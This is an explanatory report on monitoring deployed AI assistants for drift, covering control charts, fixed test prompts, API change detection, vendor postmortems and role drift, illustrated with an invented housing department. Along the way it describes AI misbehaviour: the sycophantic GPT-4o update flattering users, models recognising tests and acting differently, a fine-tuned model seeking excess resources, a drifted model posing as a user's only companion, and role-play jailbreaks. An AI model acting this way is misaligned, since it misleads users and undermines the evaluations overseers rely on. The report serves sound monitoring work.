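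Extra rules also add false alarms. The 1956 Western Electric rules add patterns to the three-sigma limit, such as eight points in a row on one side of the average. They catch shifts that the limit alone misses. In the refusal example, an eighth week above 4% would have triggered the eight-point rule. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen advise choosing the rules deliberately, preferably before collecting any data. Someone who picks a rule after looking at the chart can find a pattern in almost anything.

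The department could use two-sigma limits for missed escalations, where a late response could leave someone in danger, and three-sigma limits for the other six signals. That would produce about three false alarms a year, which a small team can investigate properly.

All these charts calculate a number from the data so far and raise an alarm the first time it passes a threshold chosen to control false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this scheme for deployed language models. An alarm doesn't identify the cause of the change.

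### Separating the reviewers from the assistant

A change in scores may come from the reviewers rather than the assistant. Zhang and Esposito worked out how to separate these two causes in the study of micro1's job-interview assistant. The 2,611 scored interviews came in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. Reviewers used a checklist covering nine areas, from how the assistant handled interruptions to audio quality, and the average of the nine was the overall index. Reviewer A scored part or all of every batch, and Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

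Their equation treats each score as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢᵣₜ = θₜ + γᵣ + εᵢᵣₜ

- *y*ᵢᵣₜ is the score that reviewer *r* gives interview *i* in batch *t*.
- θₜ is the assistant's state, meaning how reliable it really was at the time.
- γᵣ is the reviewer's severity, which is negative for someone who marks low.
- εᵢᵣₜ is everything else, such as a difficult interview or a careless mark.

When A and B score the same batch, the assistant's state is the same for both. If neither gets harder interviews, the gap between their average scores must come from a difference in how severely they score. This comparison gives the gap of 0.79 standard deviations. A's scores then put the first and last batches on a single scale.

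The same arithmetic explains why the raw average stayed almost flat. A scored all of the 9 May batch, but B scored 43% of the 10 August batch. Because B scores 0.79 lower than A, the August average was 0.34 lower (43% of 0.79) than it would have been if A had scored everything. The assistant improved by 0.48 between those dates (and by 0.53 over the whole study), but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

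The difference in severity between A and B varied by question, so it would be a mistake to correct every score by 0.79. B marked delays in the assistant's replies 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did but almost agreed with A on the structure of the conversation. B also flagged fewer critical failures. Reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether an event had occurred, such as the video freezing. The department should therefore expect its officers to agree on whether the assistant booked an inspection and to disagree on whether it was courteous, and it should estimate severity separately for each question.

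The method assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, which was not quite true. The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across nine batches, more than chance would explain. But the overall finding does not depend on the correction, because A's scores alone also show an improvement, of 0.12 standard deviations a month compared with 0.10 after the adjustment. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, nobody could tell from the scores.

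Support tickets provide a check that doesn't depend on the scoring. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems, which the same users filed through the same system. The number of interview tickets stayed flat while the number of interviews roughly doubled. This is the same direction of change as in the scores, though only some people who have a bad interview complain about it.

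### How long a result stays useful

Zhang and Esposito estimate that the interview assistant's index moved by about 0.075 standard deviations in a typical week. When they excluded movement around the three logged releases, the estimate was 0.086, so the releases accounted for hardly any of the movement. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the last release, with nothing in the log to explain it. Settings kept outside the code, an unannounced change by the vendor or a different mix of candidates could have caused it.

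The estimate that evidence goes stale after about five weeks follows from this weekly movement. Uncertainty, measured as a variance, grows by about 0.0074 a week (0.086 squared). It takes about five weeks to reach 0.04, the square of the largest change around a logged release (0.20 standard deviations). The 95% interval for this estimate runs from one week to 21. Since most of the movement came in a few jumps, a result may stay good for months and then suddenly stop being useful.

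The paper also gives a formula for how often to check:

*h* = √(2*c*/(κ*q*))

Here *h* is the number of weeks between checks, *c* is the cost of one round of checking, and *q* is the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. κ (kappa) is the weekly cost of relying on a wrong estimate, per unit of squared error. Checking every *h* weeks costs *c*/*h* a week, and relying on an ageing estimate between checks costs an average of κ*qh*/2 a week. The formula gives the interval that minimises the total, which is where the two costs are equal. It applies when each round is large enough that its sampling error is small compared with the drift between rounds.

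Zhang and Esposito did not know *c* or κ for the firm, so they don't recommend an interval. Suppose that a round costs the housing department $2,000, that κ is $20,000, and that its assistant drifts as fast as the one they studied. The formula then gives an interval of about five weeks, or between two and a half and eleven weeks across their range for the rate of drift. A department could reasonably start by checking monthly and after every known update, then shorten the interval if the results keep surprising it.

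Checking is useless if nobody acts on the results. At micro1, findings arrived every two weeks, but the live assistant changed only three times in five months. The study covers one firm and one assistant, and its 14 batches are few for estimating a rate of drift. The firm evaluated the whole service, which left no comparison group, so the study cannot show that evaluation caused the improvement.

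### Fixed test prompts

Fixed test prompts take changes in the users out of the comparison, but the answers still vary by chance. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference between two versions of a system:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome version *t* produces for prompt *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the matter to a person or authorising an action. *D* is the share of prompts whose outcome differs from one version to the next.

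Suppose the housing department has 300 such prompts. It should first run them twice on the same version. If 12 outcomes (4%) differ between the two runs, that is the noise to expect. If 30 differ after an update, the update has probably changed something, and an officer can read those 30 answers in a morning. Some of the changes may be improvements. *D* registers only changes in the kind of outcome, so an assistant that starts to state the wrong notice period would score zero. *RADE* therefore pairs *D* with scoring for correctness.

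Kaplan calls the double run a null test. Across 40 combinations of model and setting, two runs of the same 180 prompts typically gave results about three percentage points apart, even though nothing had changed. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from the models' own randomness. The judge model accounted for 2% to 16% of it, so a team that wants more precision should write more questions before it pays for a better judge. Halving the smallest change that a test can detect takes four times as many questions. Rewording existing questions helps much less. Kaplan's 180 prompts were six wordings each of 30 questions, and the analysis counted them as 30 independent items because answers to the same question tended to agree.

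When a test finds no change, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed. With 30 questions, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the subject. After a test like that, a report to the department's managers should use "probably no change larger than about ten points" instead of "no change".

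### A daily test run and its blind spots

*PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a system that runs fixed tests every day at Yellow.ai, a company that supplies customer-service assistants to businesses. A language model first turns a plain-language description of the assistant's job into test cases. Each contains a script of customer messages, made-up replies from the connected tools, and a list of requirements, such as checking a customer's eligibility before asking why they want to cancel. The system plays the script to the assistant and returns the made-up replies when the assistant calls a tool. A judge model then marks each requirement as passed or failed. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system finds the part of the system prompt responsible and drafts a repair, which a person reviews before it goes live.

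Over three weeks, the system tested 35 assistants daily, for a total of 735 runs, with an average of 52 tests per assistant. It found no failures in 728 runs. In the other seven, spread across four assistants, some tests no longer passed, and the team repaired all of them within 24 hours.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram call this 99% production reliability, but the figure is the share of test runs without a failure, not the share of customers who received good service. The seven failures also may not all have been drift. The runs contained about 38,000 tests, so a random failure in one test out of 5,500 would produce about seven bad runs even if no model had changed. The company set the model's randomness to its minimum for these tests, which reduces such failures but may not remove them. Rerunning a failed test several times before changing the system prompt would be an easy way to check, and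 would keep a team from rewriting instructions because of a random failure.

The tests also have gaps, several of which the paper acknowledges. The made-up tool replies always arrive in the expected form, whereas a real repairs database may time out. The scripts come from the written requirements, so they miss any user behaviour the requirements don't cover. The judge may pass a reply that meets every rule but doesn't help the user. GPT-4.1 was both the assistant and the judge, so a change in that model could alter the assistant's behaviour and the judging at the same time.

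Settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions about gaining more resources or access than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, its results were within about three percentage points of those from a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. Kaplan deliberately damaged a small model, and a large commercial one may behave differently. Still, operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and those that do need to run their tests on the setting that users get. They should also look at results for each subject separately, since an overall score can hide a fault.

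Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Two judge models rated how much Kaplan's prompts looked like tests, and the average was 6 out of 7, where a higher score means more like a test. The prompts that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but Kaplan does not rule out an effect. Prompts copied from real tenants' messages, with spelling mistakes kept and personal details removed, would be harder to recognise as tests.

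A fixed set also goes out of date. After a year of repairs to the system prompt, the assistant may answer those 300 questions very well and new ones badly. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set alongside the permanent one. The housing department could draw 50 new questions from each month's conversations and have an officer write down the right answer to each before anyone runs the test.

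## Changes in the model, its instructions or its servers

If the housing department's fixed test prompts suddenly get different answers, something in the service has probably changed, but the prompts don't show where. The developer may have retrained the model, a colleague may have edited the system prompt, or the cloud company may have moved some traffic to other servers. Changes that affect only the people on one server, setting or app version are much harder to find than changes that reach every user at once.

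### How a fault in a small slice disappears in the average

If a fault makes a share *s* of requests fail *d* percentage points more often, the overall failure rate rises by only *s* × *d* points. For example, if 0.8% of requests fail 20 points more often, the overall rate rises by 0.16 points. If the fault spreads to 16% of requests, the rise is 3.2 points.

In the invented department, where the assistant normally refuses to help in 4% of conversations, the smaller fault would raise the rate to 4.16%. Even a judge model that read all 50,000 weekly conversations would not trigger an alarm, because the control limits for that many conversations are 3.7% and 4.3%. But of the 400 conversations that went through the faulty part of the service, 96 would end in a refusal instead of the usual 16. That is a refusal rate of 24%, well above the upper limit of about 7% for a group that small.

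The department can calculate that rate only if its records show which part of the service handled each conversation. Four comparisons are worth planning for:

| Compare | Keep the same | A difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| This version with the last one | Test prompts and settings | An update to the model, instructions or code |
| Two routes to the same model, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's | Test prompts, settings and time of day | A fault in the servers or in how traffic reaches them |
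| Two settings, such as long and short reasoning | Test prompts and version | A fault that one setting causes or hides |
| Two groups of users | Type of question | A feature or app version that only one group has |

If staff search enough slices of the data, they will find one that looks bad by chance, so they should check any suspicion on fresh data. Kaplan did this after a preliminary run with questions about seven kinds of conduct. The overall score had not changed, but answers about gaining resources and accepting human oversight had clearly shifted. Kaplan wrote new questions on those two subjects and reported only their results.

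### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames the model's flattery on a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

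The automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test (a trial that gives some users the new version and others the old) had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and no test before launch measured it. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the update.

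A larger trial might not have helped, because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. People often like an assistant that agrees with them, and this preference helped cause the fault and then helped the update pass the trial. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied in Claude's conversations had the same weakness. The housing department should therefore not treat tenants' preference for an update as a reason to approve it. It could give the old and new versions the same 50 mistaken claims, such as "I can stop paying rent until the boiler works", and count how often each agrees.

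By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company now treats behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

### Anthropic's three server faults

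Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips and offers them through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In August 2025 three faults in these systems overlapped. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on 5 August, when the system started sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

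The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third arose when engineers rewrote the code that picks the next piece of text and removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable next piece. Whether this fault appeared depended on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could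 work once and fail the next time.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation and did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change. A test on a correctly configured server can't detect that some users are reaching the wrong server. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

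### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three of these changes.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen, so the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and told users about it. Its tests had correctly shown that replies would be much faster but slightly worse, but the company misjudged what its users wanted. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

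The second was a programming error. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead it cleared that reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The assistant repeated itself and made odd choices. Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the error. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

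The third was a new line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required a more detailed answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The housing department could do the same with its own system prompt, which probably contains instructions that nobody has tested separately.

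The complaints had begun in early March, but each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a vague general decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company first attributed the complaints to changes it had made for speed and in response to feedback. Some customers felt that Anthropic was blaming them. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan doesn't explain how the team calculated that figure, and it isn't comparable with the 3%, which concerns one instruction on one test. Still, customers who take their own measurements can give a vendor more specific evidence than their impressions.

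### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models developed a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company traced the habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch, but the numbers did not seem alarming.

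The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI divided the traffic by setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

Because of that result, the company went back to the training and compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The signal that rewarded a nerdy style had scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

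But a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, a model rewarded for a habit in one setting may carry it into others, and developers can then reinforce the habit by training the model on its own outputs.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But the company had already begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having had that personality. Staff noticed at once when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. Responses from the Nerdy personality had the most cases and were the best place to find the cause, but retiring the personality did not remove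 the habit from the model.

### What found these faults

The dates in the companies' accounts show how long each fault lasted:

| Fault | Time live | What pointed to it | What had missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 5 days | User feedback, and testers' unease before launch | Automated tests and an A/B test |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 30 days before the main fix | User complaints | Benchmarks, spot checks and a trial release to a small group |
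| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | The investigation that followed those complaints | The same checks |
| Claude's fault in picking the next piece of text | 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | The same investigation and further complaints | The same checks |
| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 34 days | User complaints | Nothing, as tests had shown a small loss |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 15 days | User complaints | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
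| Length limits in Claude Code | 4 days | Removing lines from the prompt | Several weeks of tests |
| Goblins | About five months, across several models | Users and staff, then a comparison of personalities | Routine tests and training measurements |

People noticed most of these faults before tests detected them, but could rarely say what was wrong. The flattering update reached everyone within two days and was in use only briefly. The server faults and the lost reasoning affected only some people, and the mix of good and bad reports helped make these faults harder to spot. Comparing settings or versions of a prompt then narrowed down the cause.

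The companies wrote these accounts and may have left out more embarrassing faults, or ones nobody noticed. The cases therefore probably overstate how well user complaints reveal faults. Users can see flattery, stray Thai characters and goblins, but few would recognise a wrong notice period. To catch errors like that, the department needs tests with known answers.

An investigation can also end without a clear cause, and a vendor's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex team had found no single large fault behind complaints about the assistant, only shifts in its behaviour and several smaller defects. An outside developer later traced another defect that had shipped on 1 October 2025, weeks before the team published its findings. According to the developer's own account, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*,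 the cause was reported on 8 January 2026.

### Updates behind an unchanged name

Deployers usually access a model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. They choose the model by name, but the vendor can change what that name refers to.

Worry about model changes spread after *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

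Most of the drop in GPT-4's accuracy came from a change in how it responded to one instruction, so the drop isn't good evidence that the model had become much worse at mathematics. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version supplied it, in answers that averaged 638 characters, while the June version averaged four characters and usually just answered yes or no. Without that request, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite, so it scored about as well as a program that always gave the same answer. Because versions can respond so differently to the same instruction, a system prompt that works well with one may fail with the next.

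OpenAI had labelled both versions with their dates, so the study showed how much two versions can differ, not that the company had secretly swapped them. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe something closer to a silent change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They tested how models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using 14 opening prompts and 20 exchanges for each. A test of "gpt-5-chat-latest" in August 2025 had found about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support. In October, the ratio for the same model name was roughly reversed.

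Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same across the same two months, which makes a difference in the test set-up a less likely explanation. Customers can expect updates to a model whose name ends in "latest", but they can't tell from the name when one has happened.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can behave differently through the API than in an app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. The housing department should therefore send its test prompts through the same page and filters as tenants' messages.

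Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes on a larger scale. They checked 189 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single provider) every hour, some of them for four months or more. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, a rate of about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Without the providers' records, nobody can say how many of the 37 changes were real or whether users would have noticed them.

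### What a deployer can check from outside

The method in that study costs very little. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some APIs return the highest of these along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one piece of text in reply, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. They then compared the averages from one 24-hour window with those from the next:

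*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of the *i*th piece of text in the two windows, and *m* is the number of pieces compared. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers reported a change only when *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeated runs of a 100-question algebra test. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities.

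A newer method needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness at its minimum, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but a tied prompt produces sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which one word appears every time. The procedure is simple:

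1. Send many very short prompts three times each and keep up to five that give more than one answer.
2. Send each of those 50 times to learn the normal mix of answers.
3. At every later check, send each one three times and compare the results with that mix.

Over 23 days of daily checks, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. In its public list of changes, one provider confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger, newer one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because that also hides the first word. In a wider search, the researchers found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the endpoints.

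A deployer that uses an open-weight model can also run an authentic copy and compare its answers with the vendor's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for detecting vendors that quietly serve a compressed or altered model to save money. The test avoids queries with a recognisable pattern, since a dishonest vendor could spot them and send them to the genuine model.

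These checks can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. One of the 37 suspected changes in the hourly study was probably a superficial difference in how the software divided text into pieces. The checks can also easily miss faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, a check of 15 requests would have only an 11% chance of reaching that server at all. The department should therefore use these checks to decide when to do extra runs of its 300 fixed prompts, while still running those prompts on their usual schedule.

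Suppose that the cheap check raises an alarm one Tuesday. The department's staff could proceed as follows:

- They look in their own log for edits to the system prompt, the documents or the tools.
- They read the vendor's release notes and status page. On 27 October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services for that model, though the early notice gave no cause.
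- They run the fixed prompts through the live service and through a second route to the same model. In August 2025 this could have helped Anthropic's customers, because misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.
- If both routes have changed, they rerun the prompts with last month's system prompt. If the old answers return, the department's own edit is the likely cause. If they don't, staff send the vendor the prompts, answers and times.

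The department can make this work easier by requesting a dated model version where the vendor offers one and by setting the reasoning effort itself instead of accepting the default. Anthropic's lower default affected customers who had built on its Agent SDK, a toolkit for making assistants, but not those who used its API directly. A team that relies on such a toolkit also needs to record the toolkit's version, since an update can change the assistant's behaviour even when the model and the system prompt stay the same.

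## When the assistant leaves its assigned role

An assistant can also depart from its role description when nobody has changed the model, its instructions or its servers. This is role drift. Something in the conversation triggers it, such as a tenant who keeps pressing for an opinion. If housing officers start using the assistant to rank families, that is a separate problem, because they have changed its purpose.

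When an assistant leaves its role, the organisation should first check that the live service has the approved instructions. Brennan and Cheong describe a tool that searched an archive of about 6,900 documents through six personas, each with its own written priorities. When the team moved the tool to a new development environment, three of the six personas were replaced by ones nobody had specified. An AI assistant in the new environment had apparently written them, and several paired ethnically coded names with stereotyped roles. This happened before anyone used the tool there, so searching conversations could not have revealed the cause. The invented housing department can catch such a change with a program that compares the live system prompt with the approved text every day. The fixed test prompts provide a second check, because a replaced role should change some of the answers.

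### Turning a role description into labels

"Did the assistant stay in its role?" is too vague a question to put to a reviewer or a judge model. The study of voice assistants for older adults, *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, broke it into smaller ones. Each type of session had a written goal, required steps and limits. Three people labelled the assistant's turns in 60 sessions and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. A judge model then applied the final definitions to the rest. Three of the labels suit the housing department:

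| Label | In the care study | In the housing department |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | The assistant gives advice in a session meant only for asking about symptoms | It drafts a tenant's case for a hearing |
| Crossed boundary | It oversteps the limits of its role as a tool and not a clinician | It tells a tenant that an eviction notice is invalid |
| Skipped procedure | It bundles unrelated questions together or ends the session too soon | It discusses arrears without first offering a housing officer |

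Consider an invented tenant who has received an arrears letter, a reply form and a hearing date. The assistant gives 12 replies:

| Replies | What the assistant does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Explains which boxes to fill in, what to attach and when the form is due | In role |
| 6 | Drafts a full statement for the box headed "reason for arrears" | Wrong function |
| 7 | Improves the draft after the tenant mentions a fear of eviction, but does not offer a housing officer | Skipped procedure |
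| 8 | Explains that the letter gave too little notice and is probably invalid | Crossed boundary |
| 9 | Suggests how to argue this at the hearing | Crossed boundary |
| 10–12 | Returns to the deadline and the address for the form | In role |

Each reply follows naturally from the one before, so reviewers have to compare every reply with the role description rather than with the previous one. The tenant may well give the conversation a thumbs-up, and would probably say the assistant had become more useful and better attuned to them. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) argues that an assistant can seem this way to a person while it drifts, though the paper is theoretical and has no data.

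Four of the 12 replies are out of role, and because they are consecutive, they count as one episode. The department should report the share of replies, the number of episodes and the share of conversations affected, since these can give quite different impressions. In the care study, drift made up about a tenth of the assistant's turns, but its 214 episodes occurred in more than a third of the sessions (160 of 449).

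The kind of drift also varied with the type of session. In check-ins on memory and thinking, 34 of 38 episodes included a wrong function. In sessions on physical wellness, 49 of 65 included a crossed boundary. These problems need different fixes, which a single overall rate would not show.

To see when drift happens, the researchers divided each session into ten equal parts, calculated the share of drift turns in each part, and averaged across sessions. In physical wellness sessions, the share rose from 3% to a peak of 38% (95% interval 25% to 50%). These sessions contained only about ten assistant turns each, so each part is roughly one reply. The housing department's conversations vary much more in length, and this method puts the 5th reply of 10 and the 25th of 50 in the same place. The department should therefore also plot drift by reply number.

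The drift labels were the weakest measurement in the study, which treats them as exploratory. In a check of 12 new sessions, the judge found 15 of the 30 drift turns that people found, with no false alarms. On another 36 sessions, its drift rates agreed only weakly with the human ones. The true rate may therefore be higher than a tenth, and the curve has the right shape only if the judge misses drift about equally often early and late in a session.

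These labels also capture little of what an assistant leaves out. In physical wellness sessions, the care assistant delivered only about 54% of the required elements drawn from proven treatments, even when the conversation was coherent. Similarly, the housing assistant could answer every question within its role and never mention that the tenant has to sign the form. The department needs a separate list of required steps and a count of how many the assistant completed.

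### Whether drift builds up

The evidence from other studies is mostly against the idea that drift accumulates as a conversation goes on, although the curve from the care study appears to show this. Yao proposes that drift accumulates because each reply stays in the conversation and becomes material for the next, so the person's newest message constrains the assistant less and less. If that is right, shorter conversations should help.

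*ContextEcho* measured drift in long coding sessions by copying a session at a chosen point, asking the copy an unrelated question, and then discarding the copy. This leaves the original session undisturbed. The researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). The drift gap is

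Δ = (1/*m*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ)

where *m* is the number of questions, *F*ᵢ is the score on question *i* after the filler and *R*ᵢ is the score after the real session. Because both texts are equally long, length alone should not produce a gap. One question asked for the model's favourite programming language. In one comparison, the model disclaimed any preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

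The main comparison put five such questions to 23 models, using one session with 1,242 user turns. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In tests of newer models, added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none. All 23 models in the main comparison read a transcript Claude had produced, so the results don't show how far each would drift in a session of its own.

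Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Compressing the conversation may have failed to reset the drift because there was no gradual build-up to clear. Over 169 compressions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03. The average gap was only 0.165, so compression may remove a little of the drift, but not most of it. Text from unrelated coding sessions caused a similar shift, which suggests that even a short summary of real work could sustain the drift.

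The size of the gap depends heavily on which model judges it. Scores from five judge models differed on whether the average gap across the 57 sessions was above or below zero, although they largely agreed on which models drifted more. An opinion about Python is also harmless, but the study had a more practical test that told models to output one command with no introduction. After the real session, the four Anthropic models broke this rule more often, and several other companies' models gave much longer answers.

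### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it produces text. They prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each character. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its ordinary behaviour.

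The researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Conversations about emotional problems, or about the AI's own nature, moved them away. Anthropic's example of a message that tends to do this is someone describing a pottery class where their hands shook too much to centre the clay.

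The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. The earlier conversation shapes the latest message, so this doesn't rule out a gradual slide. But it is another reason to suspect that the conversations' subject, as well as their length, shaped the care study's curve.

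Position on the axis has some bearing on safety. The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often it went along with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In one simulated conversation, a drifted model presented itself as a distressed user's only companion. The researchers tried to prevent such replies with a method called activation capping:

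*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The second term is zero unless the position falls below τ, in which case it adds back the shortfall. On prompts that use role-play to get around a model's safeguards, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

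A deployer that reaches its model through an API can't use this method, because it requires access to the activations. Even with access, the method could miss the housing department's problem, because the axis measures distance from a general-purpose assistant and "lawyer" was one of the roles close to the Assistant end. A model that calmly tells a tenant that a notice is invalid could therefore look entirely normal. The three models were also much less capable than the strongest of their time, and the researchers used them without step-by-step reasoning, so current commercial models may behave differently.

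### Checking whether the users changed instead

If an assistant keeps notes between sessions, its behaviour can shift over weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between 110 people and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Participants talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, and it remembered earlier sessions. A judge model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress about an outside event, and each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a follow-up question.

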